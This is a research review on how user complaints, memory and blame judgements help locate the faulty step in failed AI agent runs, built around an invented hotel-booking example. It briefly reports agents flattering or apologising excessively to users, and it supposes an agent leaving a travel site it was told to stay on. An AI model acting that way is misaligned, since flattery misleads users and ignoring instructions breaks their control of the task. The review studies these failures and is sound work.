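In an early study of ordinary chatbots, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request. In 31 the user told the model it was wrong, 18 times with some information about the error or how to fix it and 13 times without. The rest were requests for clarification (24) and praise (9). The study defined feedback as referring to the model's last response, so locating the error was hardly an issue, but an agent may take a hundred steps to produce its last response.

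Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in a set of chatbot conversations, and found feedback in 73 of the 108 second messages. WildFeedback, an automatic search of about a million ChatGPT conversations, found it in under 4% of them. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined feedback, since only a broader definition would count a rephrased question.

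Users often object to what coding agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting interruptions. Not all of this pushback is complaint about an error, because the category includes users who changed their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"). The labels are also rough. The small language model that assigned them agreed with human judgements on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and on the type of pushback in 67.

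The most useful breakdown for grounding comes from *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a sample of the same data to examine 331 messages in which users corrected or clarified something. In 178 of them (54%), the user pointed out a discrepancy in the work, but in only 43 (13% of all the messages) did the user also say what they wanted instead. Those 43 are roughly the kind of complaint that narrows the set of candidate steps most. The share of complaints that can be used this way is somewhat higher than 13%, because the original request often shows what the user wanted. For example, "You booked March" is enough if the user asked for May at the start.

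Knowing what was wrong often doesn't reveal why. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes of pushback from 20,574 coding sessions and had a language model label the symptom and cause of each. The model couldn't determine the cause from the log in 27% of all episodes and about half of faulty-code episodes. The researchers had shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters, so the text they cut may have contained some of those causes. People also find cause hard to judge, and two human annotators agreed on it only 65% of the time.

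Studies differ widely on how often complaints arise because the agent forgot what the user had told it. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted correction messages from 16,000 agent sessions by keyword and assigned about 7,000 to "context loss", more than to their other four categories combined. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4% of episodes to context loss, and 36% to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. The studies used different data, but their different methods probably matter more. "I already told you this" sounds like a complaint about forgetting, whatever the agent actually did. The distinction matters for locating the error, because an ignored instruction can at least be matched to the step that violated it, while forgetting leaves no entry in the log.

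Interviews suggest why so many complaints give so little detail. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spoke to 16 users of conversational assistants, who tended to react to the most recent reply and give vague instructions such as "improve the flow". Several said they found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Some users don't know what went wrong, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using AI agents, includes a category for this in its coding scheme. Feedback on the latest reply will tend to describe where an error showed, but its meaning may depend on something much earlier. Tang and colleagues had their model read whole sessions because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3.

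Recorded objections can nonetheless help identify particular actions. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, had a language model pick out the actions that users had corrected, objected to or reversed in 89 coding sessions. They then replayed the sessions with a simulated user and two agents, one told to avoid those actions and one told to repeat them. The agent that avoided them won 66% of the comparisons, judged by how much work each agent completed and how many messages the user had to send. This is indirect evidence that the model had picked actions that mattered, but it is weaker than it looks because the advantage was small and not statistically significant with three other designs of simulated user.

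A system can also ask for what the complaint leaves out. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface with aids for giving feedback, and the 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. In the Lyon case, "What is wrong with the booking?" is a better question than "Which search do you mean?" The answer "it's in March" leads straight to step 2, whereas "the hotel search" would still leave nine steps to check and would rule out the step with the wrong month.

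## How well people remember when something went wrong

A user who says that a run went wrong after the search is usually relying on memory of both what looked wrong and what the agent was doing around that time. No published study seems to have tested this memory directly by having people use an AI agent and later asking them which step it got wrong. The closest evidence comes from people reporting their own trouble with ordinary software, and from laboratory tests of memory for the order of events.

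### Reports that arrive minutes late

Castillo and Hartson, in *Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?*, describe a trial in which 24 students from outside computer science reported software problems without an expert's help. Each student did the same six search tasks on the Internet Movie Database, such as finding the four most recent films directed by Steven Spielberg. Whenever they ran into difficulty, they had to click a "Report Incident" button and fill in a form, which they had all practised beforehand. The experimenters recorded every session, went through the 24 one-hour tapes twice, and marked each incident they could see.

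The students reported most of the incidents of medium or high severity. Of their 74 reports, 66 matched incidents among the 97 that the experimenters found, and the other eight described minor problems that the tapes didn't show. Castillo and Hartson say that the students reported 40 of the 52 incidents of medium or high severity (77%) and 15 of the 45 minor ones, but these figures account for only 55 of the 66 matches. They also say that 26 of the 31 missed incidents were minor, which would mean that the students reported 47 of the 52 more serious ones (90%).

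The students were much worse at reporting on time. They were told to report each incident immediately, but they sent 52 of the 74 reports (70%) after the task had ended. Castillo and Hartson rewatched all the tapes to measure the delay between when an incident first became evident and when it was reported. The delay averaged about two and a half minutes overall, 24 seconds for minor incidents, and four and a half minutes for severe ones. Someone with a serious problem is probably busy trying to solve it, and may not understand it well enough to describe until later.

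Castillo and Hartson had planned for the software to save the two minutes of screen activity before each click, so that designers could see the problem for themselves. But the delays were so long that these clips would rarely have shown the incident. Castillo and Hartson redesigned the tool so that users could start a recording and act out the problem again.

The study was exploratory and used no significance tests, so the exact delays shouldn't carry much weight. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique*, a later quantitative test of the method with 365 reports, found that remote users and laboratory users differed on only one measure. The comparison covered the number and severity of the incidents reported, so it supports the claim that users can report their own problems but provides no evidence about the delays.

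A delay of a few minutes can cover many steps of an agent's run. The *Marathoner* coding agent took about 30 seconds per step, so a delay of four and a half minutes would be nine steps. A program that searched only the last few steps before a complaint would tend to miss severe errors most often, since people took longest to report those. Castillo and Hartson also measured the delay from when the trouble became visible, so it doesn't include the steps between an error and its first visible sign. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, those steps often made up more than half the run.

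### Undo and erase as markers

To get around the delay, people can mark the moment with a single click and describe it afterwards. Akers, Simpson and colleagues, in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, tested this with 35 people using Google SketchUp, a program for making 3D models. Each person spent 15 minutes drawing either a bridge or a room, and whenever they had a problem they clicked a button that recorded only the time. The program also logged every use of undo and erase. Straight afterwards, the researchers cut a 20-second video clip around each of these events, merging clips that overlapped. The participants watched the clips in pairs, with one person explaining what had happened and the other asking questions until the explanation was clear.

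People could explain almost all of these moments once they saw them again. Of the 353 clips, the researchers discarded 25 because the explanation and video together were too unclear, and four because the person couldn't remember enough to answer the questions.

The remaining clips revealed 95 different usability problems. Undo and erase events uncovered 74 of them, including 23 of the 25 (92%) that independent raters judged severe. Some of the severe problems would not have been found through self-reports alone, but Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012) report in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* that the events uncovered only 5% more severe problems than participants reported themselves. When they repeated the experiment with Photoshop, both methods found the same number.

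Undo and erase events also produced more false alarms than self-reports. In SketchUp, 27% of the undo and erase clips showed no problem, compared with 1% of the self-reported ones. All of the false alarms in the first group came from erasing, because people often erase guide lines as part of normal work. In Photoshop the rates were much closer, at 4.9% and 3.1%.

The participants also explained why they hadn't reported some of the problems that made them undo or erase something. In 30 of their 52 explanations, they blamed themselves and not the program, although the researchers had repeatedly told them to disregard blame. In 16 they thought the problem was too minor, and in only six had they forgotten to report it. Akers and colleagues point out that people may not be good judges of their own reasons. Still, a training system shouldn't treat a user's silence as approval, since someone whose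 agent mistakenly books March may assume that they typed the wrong month.

Users of agents leave similar traces when they stop a run, reverse a change to a file or cancel a booking. These traces are most useful when the user also describes the problem. If a user restores one of six edited files and writes "this broke the login", the restored file narrows the search to the steps that changed it, and the message gives the symptom. However, Akers and colleagues studied people undoing their own work, so nobody knows how well the detection rates from that study apply to people undoing an agent's work.

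Even in SketchUp, an undo event was a better guide to roughly when someone was having trouble than to exactly which action caused it. Of the 215 problem instances the researchers identified, 35 were incidental to the event that triggered the clip, meaning the user happened to be having other trouble within the same 20 seconds.

Backtracking was also less effective at revealing features that people never discovered, and possibly at revealing poor strategies. The nearest equivalents in an agent run are missing actions and bad plans. When the user undoes something the agent did, they usually undo the visible result. For example, cancelling the Lyon booking points to the payment at step 11, even though the agent chose the wrong month at step 2. The agent's own corrections are also a poor guide, because they mostly mark errors it recovered from, which the user is unlikely to be complaining about.

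### Memory for order

A user who says "It went wrong after the search" is making a claim about order. Psychologists test memory for order by showing people a sequence of items and then asking which of two came later. Much of this research concerns event boundaries, which are noticeable changes that divide experience into separate events in memory. For a user watching an agent, the move from searching for a hotel to booking one is probably such a boundary.

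In *Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context*, Pu, Kong and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with about 30 people in each. Participants saw lists of 36 pictures of objects in coloured frames and tried to remember the order. A change in frame colour marked an event boundary. After each list, they judged which picture in a pair had come later. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the main differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

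| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: new colour every 6 pictures | Pairs within an event against pairs across a boundary | 6 to 14 better |
| 1 | Pairs within an event against the same positions in a list without boundaries | 1 to 9 better |
| 1 | Pairs across a boundary against the same positions in a list without boundaries | 1 to 10 worse |
| 2: new colour every 4 pictures | Pairs within an event against pairs across a boundary | 13 to 32 better |
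| 2 | Pairs across a boundary with three pictures between them against pairs with one | 3 to 17 better |
| 3: every 4 or every 6 | Pairs across a boundary in lists of short events against lists of long events | 5 to 15 better |
| 4: every 3 or 6 | Pairs across a boundary from early positions in events against later ones | 2 to 8 better |

Boundaries therefore helped people remember the order of things within an event, but made it harder to remember the order of things separated by a boundary. In the first experiment, the interaction between boundaries and the position of the pair accounted for about 6% of the variance in accuracy. In the second, the kind of pair accounted for about 25%.

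Pu and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each picture is stored together with a mental context, represented by 100 features that are either on or off. Between boundaries the context drifts at a rate $p$, and at a boundary a proportion $\lambda$ of it returns to its starting state $C_1$:

$$C_t = (1-p)\,C_{t-1} + p\,C^{\text{IN}} \quad \text{(no boundary)}$$

$$C_t = (1-\lambda)\left[(1-p)\,C_{t-1} + p\,C^{\text{IN}}\right] + \lambda\, C_1 \quad \text{(boundary)}$$

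where $C^{\text{IN}}$ is random noise. To decide which of two pictures came later, a person recalls both contexts and picks the picture whose context differs more from $C_1$.

A short calculation shows why a boundary makes the order of pictures harder to remember. With the values Pu and colleagues used, $p=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the weight of the starting context is $0.98^3 \approx 0.941$ at picture 4 and $0.98^5 \approx 0.904$ at picture 6, a difference of 0.037. If a boundary comes at picture 7, the weight rises to $0.8 \times 0.98 \times 0.904 + 0.2 \approx 0.909$, then falls to 0.890 at picture 8. Pictures 6 and 8 are as far apart as pictures 4 and 6, but their weights differ by only about 0.013, so they are harder to put in order. With these values, the model explained 64% of the variance in the average results across the four experiments.

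In these lists, participants remembered the order of late pairs less well than that of early pairs, especially without boundaries, although one might expect people to remember the order of the most recent events best. Participants judged pairs from the first half of each list first, so the delay before testing was longer for the late pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

Sounds can act as boundaries too. Clewett, Gasser and Davachi (2020), in *Pupil-linked arousal signals track the temporal organization of events in memory*, played a tone in one ear before each of 32 pictures and switched ears after every eight. In three experiments, people were worse at remembering the order of two pictures when a switch came between them, with effect sizes of 0.82, 1.09 and 0.50 standard deviations. They also judged those pictures to be further apart than equally spaced pictures with no switch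 between them. If users of agents make the same mistake, they won't reliably remember whether an error came immediately after the search or some time later.

These effects don't always replicate. Chandreswaran, Stawarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks*, tested 24 people on a similar task with tones and reproduced only one of three earlier effects. People better remembered the tone that accompanied the first picture after a switch. The effect on memory for order was small (0.27 standard deviations) and not statistically significant, but participants ordered pictures only slightly better than chance whether or not there was a switch between them, which made a difference hard to detect. The study also tested memory for two films. People were 7 to 23 points less accurate at ordering images from *Birdman* when there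 was a scene change between them, but scene changes made no significant difference for *Sherlock*.

If boundaries do have this effect on people watching agents, it is hard to judge whether something happened "after the search", because that means comparing moments on either side of a boundary. People should be more reliable when the moments are far apart, so the doubt is mostly about steps close to the boundary. A program could allow for this by also keeping a few steps from just before the event the user names. In the Lyon run, keeping just two extra steps would return the false note at step 7 to the smaller candidate set. None of these experiments shows how many steps to add.

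Lists of unrelated pictures also leave out something that helps people remember an agent's work, which is that its steps follow a logic. Nobody needs a good memory to know that the agent chose the hotel before paying for it. The laboratory results probably apply better to steps that could have come in either order, such as checking prices and reading reviews. Logic can mislead as well, since a person who works out where an error must have happened may come to remember it there. (Which of the events they remember people then choose to blame is a separate question.)

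### Steps the user never saw

The people in all these studies had either performed the actions themselves or watched every item and tried to remember it. Many users of agents do neither. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study of people programming with AI, reports that the most common cycle of work with an agent went straight from the prompt to the running app, without a look at the AI's output or the code. Participants viewed the app in 83% of cycles with the agent and 47% of cycles with non-agent AI. Someone working this way may remember when the app first went wrong, but can't remember the edit responsible, because they never saw it.

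People can also miss an error that happens while they are using the agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. OpenAI's web agent, Operator, generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice the error. Many blamed the lack of progress on incompatible websites, their own security settings or their own mistakes. A developer who relies on such a complaint could look in the wrong part of the run, even if the user remembers exactly when progress stopped.

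When people are doing other things at the same time, whether they notice an error depends on luck. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people run three web tasks at once, including comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the users didn't live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

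The closest study to a memory test for agent failures is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which involved 73 experienced users. The researchers first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and the rest gave vaguer or more general answers. The researchers then showed each person short scenarios of five kinds of failure and asked whether they had experienced them. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted had almost no correlation with how often they recognised it from a scenario (−0.06). For example, 13 of 16 people said they had experienced excessive flattery or apology from an agent, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

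This gap probably overstates how much people forget. The first question called for a single example, and people naturally choose a striking one. The study also tested memory for kinds of failure over a person's whole experience with agents, not for the steps of one run. Still, as in the SketchUp experiment, people had more to say when something prompted their memory. Showing the user a few moments from the run is therefore likely to get a more useful answer than asking when it went wrong.

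People can also forget who did what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants tried to say where each idea and sentence had come from. The odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence than when the person had done both alone. Such a drop would take someone from 19 right answers in 20 to about 10. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy.

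Most complaints about agents presumably come much sooner than a week after the run, so the confusion should be milder. It could still matter in long sessions where the user and the agent both edit a plan. A user might blame the agent for an assumption they made themselves, or take the blame for one the agent made. Whoever investigates the complaint can check the trajectory to see who made the assumption, if it records the user's edits as well as the agent's.

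Recording what the user had on screen would also help, because users can remember only the parts of a run they saw. Suppose the Lyon user looked once while the agent was searching for reviews, and not again until the final report. Then "the search" is almost certainly step 8, and "after" probably refers to step 12, where they read about the booking.

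## Which event in a chain people blame

Even a user who watched the whole run and remembers it perfectly has to choose what to complain about. Every event that was necessary for the result is equally a cause under the but-for test. But people who know the full sequence still see some events as more of a cause than others, and their choice depends partly on how the events are connected.

In a causal chain, each event causes the next, as when dominoes fall. In a temporal chain, independent events follow one another and together produce the result. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a pet fish that dies of overfeeding because the mother feeds it in the morning, the children in the afternoon and the father in the evening.

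The Lyon booking contains both kinds of chain. The wrong month at step 2 led to a search for March, a March price and a March reservation, which is a causal chain. The wrong month and the false note about cancellation are independent errors, so they form a temporal chain.

### First in a causal chain, last in a temporal one

People tend to blame the first event in a causal chain, a tendency psychologists call a primacy effect. Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) described someone who arrives late because of such a chain. People rated the earliest event as a greater cause of the lateness than any later one, according to *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* by Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues.

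*Relative importance of prior and immediate events* describes two more experiments that found this primacy effect. In one, 170 students judged the members of a team who had either started or finished solving a problem, and in the other, 206 students rated the causes of four life events. The second showed that the effect came from the causal order of the events, not their order in time, and appeared only when the events were about equally relevant to the outcome. However, Gerstenberg and colleagues mention a 1995 study by N'gbala and Branscombe in which people gave more weight to a later event in a causal chain.

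People also trace harm back through the actions of others. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, April 2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 participants on actions that spread from person to person. Participants traced the behavior back across two degrees of separation and blamed the person who started it, more so when the consequences were worse. *The responsibility of setting a bad example* (2024) reports five studies with 945 participants, in which people blamed someone for harmful acts that others had copied from them.

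People usually blame the last event in a temporal chain. The standard demonstration is a coin game by Miller and Gunasegaram (1990), which Segura and McCloy (2003) retell in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails, and they win nothing. Either coin could have changed the result and neither player could control theirs, but 92% of participants expected Jones to blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones.

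Replications have largely supported this recency effect in games of chance. Killingberg (2023) replicated the coin game with 211 people and another study with 664, including a version with four players. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also replicated the coin result, for both blame and guilt. But the effect disappeared or reversed in an extension. Nordbø thinks this may have been because the players had a choice. An agent also chooses its actions, so the coin game may exaggerate how strongly people would blame its last action.

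The effect is also weaker for everyday events. Segura and McCloy told 132 students about Maria, who does some household tasks, leaves home and has a car accident, and asked them to name a task she could have skipped to avoid it. When there were nine tasks, 26% named the last one and no more than 10% named any other. Nothing in the story makes one task more to blame than another, so the last task's lead probably reflects its position alone. With three or six tasks, the last one was still the most common choice, but its lead was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

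### Spellman's rule

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed a single rule that would explain both effects. People judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. For an outcome $F$ and events $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the credit or blame for event $e_i$ is proportional to

$$\left|\,P(F \mid e_1,\dots,e_i) - P(F \mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})\,\right|$$

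In the coin game, the chance of winning is 50% before anyone tosses and still 50% after Jones gets heads. Cooper's tails reduces it to zero, so under the rule Cooper gets all the blame. Once the first tile in a row of dominoes topples, the last one is nearly certain to fall, so the tiles in between barely change that probability.

Spellman tested the rule with a story about a game show. Allen does a task first, and Barry then gets an easier task if Allen did well and a harder one if he didn't. The team wins if Barry succeeds. In one version, Barry had a 90% chance of succeeding at the easier task and a 10% chance at the harder one, so Allen's performance greatly affected the team's chance of winning. Participants' ratings of the two players closely followed the changes in probability.

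People also seem to consider who made a difference when money is involved. In *Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024), five voters voted in turn on how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients responded mostly to each voter's choice and whether that vote was pivotal.

The table applies Spellman's rule to the Lyon booking, using invented probabilities. As before, the agent writes the wrong month one time in ten and misreads the cancellation terms half the time. In one version it never notices either error, and in the other it has an even chance of catching and correcting each one just before it pays. Percentages are rounded.

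| Event | Chance of failure if it never notices | Change | Chance of failure if it may notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 55% | | 29% | |
| Step 2, wrong month | 100% | +45 | 63% | +34 |
| Step 7, false note | 100% | 0 | 75% | +12 |
| Step 11, payment | 100% | 0 | 100% | +25 |

If the agent never notices its errors, the wrong month gets all the blame, because it has already made failure certain when the agent writes the false note. If the agent had made the two errors in the opposite order, the note would get all the blame. If the agent may notice its errors, the payment gets about twice as much blame as the note, because paying ends the last chance to recover, even though it introduces no new error.

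These figures apply to someone who knows the odds and follows the run from the start. Spellman found that the order in which people learn about events also affects their judgements. A user who sees only the final report might go from expecting success to being certain of failure at step 12, and by the same rule might blame the report.

### Cases the rule gets wrong

Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that some of Spellman's own data don't fit the rule. In some versions of the game show, Barry was equally good at both tasks, so it made no difference how well Allen did. When the team lost, participants still rated Allen as contributing less to the loss if he had done well.

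In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this more directly. They had 41 people rate, from 0 to 10, how responsible each athlete was in teams of three playing an invented sport. The athletes performed in turn for up to 10 points each, and a team needed 15 points to qualify. If the first two scored only 4 points between them, the team could not qualify whatever the third scored.

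When all three athletes had the same low score, participants blamed the third about two points less than the others if the team had already lost, and about the same as the others if the result was still open. This fits Spellman's rule. But even when the third athlete's score could no longer change the result, participants blamed that athlete more for a low score than for a high one.

In a second experiment, 78 people judged the same teams but were told that the athletes didn't know each other's scores. They then held the third athlete no less responsible for performing after the result was settled, as long as all three scores were equal. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a contribution would have mattered in similar situations, an idea close to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. When the Lyon agent wrote the false note, it had no information that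 the wrong month had already ruined the booking. Gerstenberg and Lagnado's account predicts that people will blame the agent for the note about as much as if the month had been right, whereas Spellman's rule may assign the note no blame.

An earlier event can also make the outcome certain without getting the blame. *Judgment Dissociation Theory* (Mandel, 2003) describes a case in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash. People choose the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death certain. Mandel proposes that people asked for a cause look for something sufficient to bring about what actually happened, but when asked how to prevent the outcome, they look for something necessary for it. Similarly, if the Lyon agent had planned for March and then lost its connection before paying, the user would presumably complain about the connection, and the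 wrong month would still be in the plan for the next attempt.

According to *Counterfactual thinking and recency effects in causal judgment* (2021), people usually say that a team's last basket won the game, not its first, but they favour the earlier event when either event alone would have been enough. The paper's proposed explanation is that people more readily imagine the recent event going differently. Changing that event changes the outcome when both events were needed, so it seems decisive, but it makes no difference when either was enough, so people credit the earlier one.

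Spellman's rule also predicts this reversal, since the first sufficient event leaves nothing for the second to add. But the rule has trouble explaining why people's judgements shifted when the researchers asked them to imagine one of the events going differently, which doesn't change any probabilities. In the Lyon booking, either error was enough, so both theories predict that a user who knows about the two errors will lean towards blaming the wrong month.

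### Breaking a rule outweighs being last

People are especially ready to blame someone who broke a rule, even an irrelevant one. Reuter and colleagues asked 1,283 people online to each read one version of a story about two coworkers, Alice and Zoe. Neither knew that their company's central computer sent an empty email whenever two people were logged in at once. When the women logged in at the same time, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 44% named only the later woman and about 40% still named both.

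In another version, only Alice was allowed to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke this rule, which had nothing to do with emails, by logging in at 9:00, and Alice followed at 9:30. Although logging in last should have counted against Alice, 62.7% of participants said that Zoe alone caused the email and only 14.7% said that Alice alone did.

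Reuter and colleagues don't settle why this happens. People may exaggerate Zoe's causal role because they want to blame her, or they may assume her morning login was unusual and so more likely to explain an unusual result.

When the breach is milder, its effect seems to combine with that of position. Segura and McCloy gave 117 students another version of the story of Maria, with eight chores and one task she did only for herself, reading a magazine. When the magazine came last in the list, 40% of students chose it as the thing to undo, compared with 31% when it came first and 19% when it came in the middle.

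### What users of agents may blame

Applying these results to complaints about agents is inference. The experiments used short stories, almost always about human actors, and told participants about every event that mattered. A user may have to explain why a run failed after hundreds of steps, most of which the user never saw.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged chains of events in which a person and an AI system produced a harmful outcome. They held the AI more responsible when the person set the goal and the AI chose the means, which is how people normally use agents. When the person chose both, participants held the person more responsible, even though the AI acted closer in time to the outcome. A user who dictated every step might therefore blame their own instructions and never complain about a step the agent carried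 out badly.

Whether users are biased toward blaming earlier or later steps probably depends on whether they can see how the steps depend on each other. A user who knows that the March price came from a March search, and the search from a March plan, sees a causal chain and should tend to blame the plan. If users see only a list of actions (searched, read reviews, chose, paid), they have no reason to connect them and may treat the list as a temporal chain, blaming the choice or the payment. Users might therefore blame a step closer to the origin if the interface showed which earlier notes each action relied on.

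Even a user who looks for where a problem began may stop at its first visible sign, such as the first error message in an agent run. Givi and Fitzgerald (2024) found a similar mistake in how people think about infection. When two people have caught the same disease, others tend to think that whoever tested positive first infected the other, even if the two are otherwise the same.

A training system could be misled more seriously when an agent disobeys an instruction. Suppose the Lyon user had told the agent to stay on one travel site, and at step 8 it searched for reviews on another. That search didn't cause either error, but if users judge agents as participants judged Zoe, many will say that the booking went wrong when the agent left the site. A system could record the disobedience as a separate fault, since the user has reason to object to it, and keep looking for the cause of the bad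 booking.

The wording of a follow-up question probably also affects which step the user blames. If Mandel is right, users asked "What caused this?" will tend to name whatever produced the final result, such as the payment, while users asked "What should the agent have done differently?" are more likely to name an earlier step where a correction would have helped. But a question that suggests a particular change, such as "Would this have been fine with the right dates?", may lead the user to blame the dates, so an open question about prevention seems safer.

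## How well people locate an error with the full record in front of them

Annotators who label failed runs for research don't have to rely on memory, because they can read and reread every step and often look up the right answer. Researchers treat these labels as correct when they test programs that look for faulty steps, so it matters how often two annotators choose the same step.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

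The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even when much of the agreement is due to chance. Suppose two people read 100 booking runs and each decides that 80 of them contain an error. Both find an error in 72 runs and both find none in 12, so they agree on 84. But two people who each labeled a random 80% of the runs as containing an error would agree, on average, on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them.

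Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

(Fleiss' kappa does the same job for three or more annotators.)

Suppose that in the 72 runs where both found an error, they chose the same step 36 times, or 50%. Random choices among 12 steps would match about 8% of the time, so kappa is $(0.50 - 0.083)/(1 - 0.083) \approx 0.45$. Percentage agreement is much lower for the step than for the existence of an error, but kappa is almost the same. Exact-step agreement can therefore look poor partly because there are 12 possible answers instead of two.

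In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether each of 17 kinds of error occurred in 42 agent runs. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.472, because most answers were "no" and they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

Two people are unlikely to pick the same step of a 100-step run by chance, so kappa for the exact step is close to the percentage agreement. Studies of long runs can therefore be roughly compared even if some report kappa and others report percentage agreement.

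### Agreeing that there is an error but not where

In a pilot for Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics reasoning, six annotators trained with a video and worked examples, then independently labelled 18 solutions written by language models. Their pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error, but 0.434 on the exact step of the first error and 0.643 on that step to within one step.

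The sample was small, with only eighteen solutions, and they contained written reasoning and no tool use. They were probably also short, since the main study's 15.1% chance rate for matching the exact step implies about seven steps per solution. In a seven-step solution, two random choices fall within one step of each other 39% of the time, so 0.643 is less impressive than it looks.

In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels that two language models produced through a debate. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of solutions. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures are roughly 0.58 and 0.43, assuming that both found errors at about the rate in the final labels. Locating the error was still harder than detecting one, but the gap was smaller than in the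 raw percentages.

Annotators can often judge whether a run failed by comparing its final state with the request. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents using a computer had fully completed their tasks. Depending on the agent, they agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, with kappa between 0.77 and 0.88.

Locating the fault requires many more judgements. In a pilot for *TRAJDEBUG*, three computer-science undergraduates read 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.538 on whether a step contained an error, but 0.378 on whether an error they had agreed on was later repaired, persisted to the end or had no effect. Judging an error's consequences seems to be harder than spotting it, which is a problem for any label that depends on what caused the failure.

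### Agreement on agent runs

The table lists annotators' agreement on the exact step at fault before they settled their differences. Definitions of that step vary, as do the rules for dividing a run into steps.

| Labels | Kind of run | Annotators | Exact-step agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajErrBench, from *TRAJDEBUG* | Customer service, 29 steps on average | Three per run, from a pool of 20 | 91.2%, Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
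| TrajErrBench | Coding, 120 steps on average | Three per run, from the same pool | 66.7%, Fleiss' kappa 0.674 |
| CUAErrorBench, from *CUADebug* | Desktop tasks, mostly with a limit of 50 steps | Two per run, from a research team of six | 85.8% |
| RootSE, from *TrajAudit* | Coding, about 50 steps on average | Two developers | Cohen's kappa 0.78 |
| CodeTraceBench, from *CodeTracer* | Coding, about 20 to 44 steps on average, depending on the agent | The paper's authors | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
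| LongRCA Bench | Coding, web, travel and service tasks, 156 steps on average | 22 computer-science students | 40.3% |

(Kappa can't be higher than percentage agreement, so one of the two figures for TrajErrBench's coding runs must be slightly off. The difference is too small to matter.)

The last row is the outlier. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), more than one student labelled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The students had factual summaries written by a language model to help them navigate the runs, but the summaries didn't suggest a cause. Counting labels within five steps of each other as agreement raised the rate only from 40.3% to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of pairs the labels were more than 20 steps apart.

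Gaps of more than 20 steps suggest that the students were usually blaming different events. They do sometimes disagree about where the same event began, but those gaps would mostly have been small. In one travel-planning run, for example, an agent at steps 73 to 77 recorded nightly prices as totals for a two-night stay. The reference label is step 73, but the property the agent eventually chose appears at step 74, so an annotator could reasonably have picked either.

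For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of 184 failed runs, three experts each labelled a third of the runs and marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% depending on the expert. They discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, partly because the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was there.

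### Why some annotators agree more

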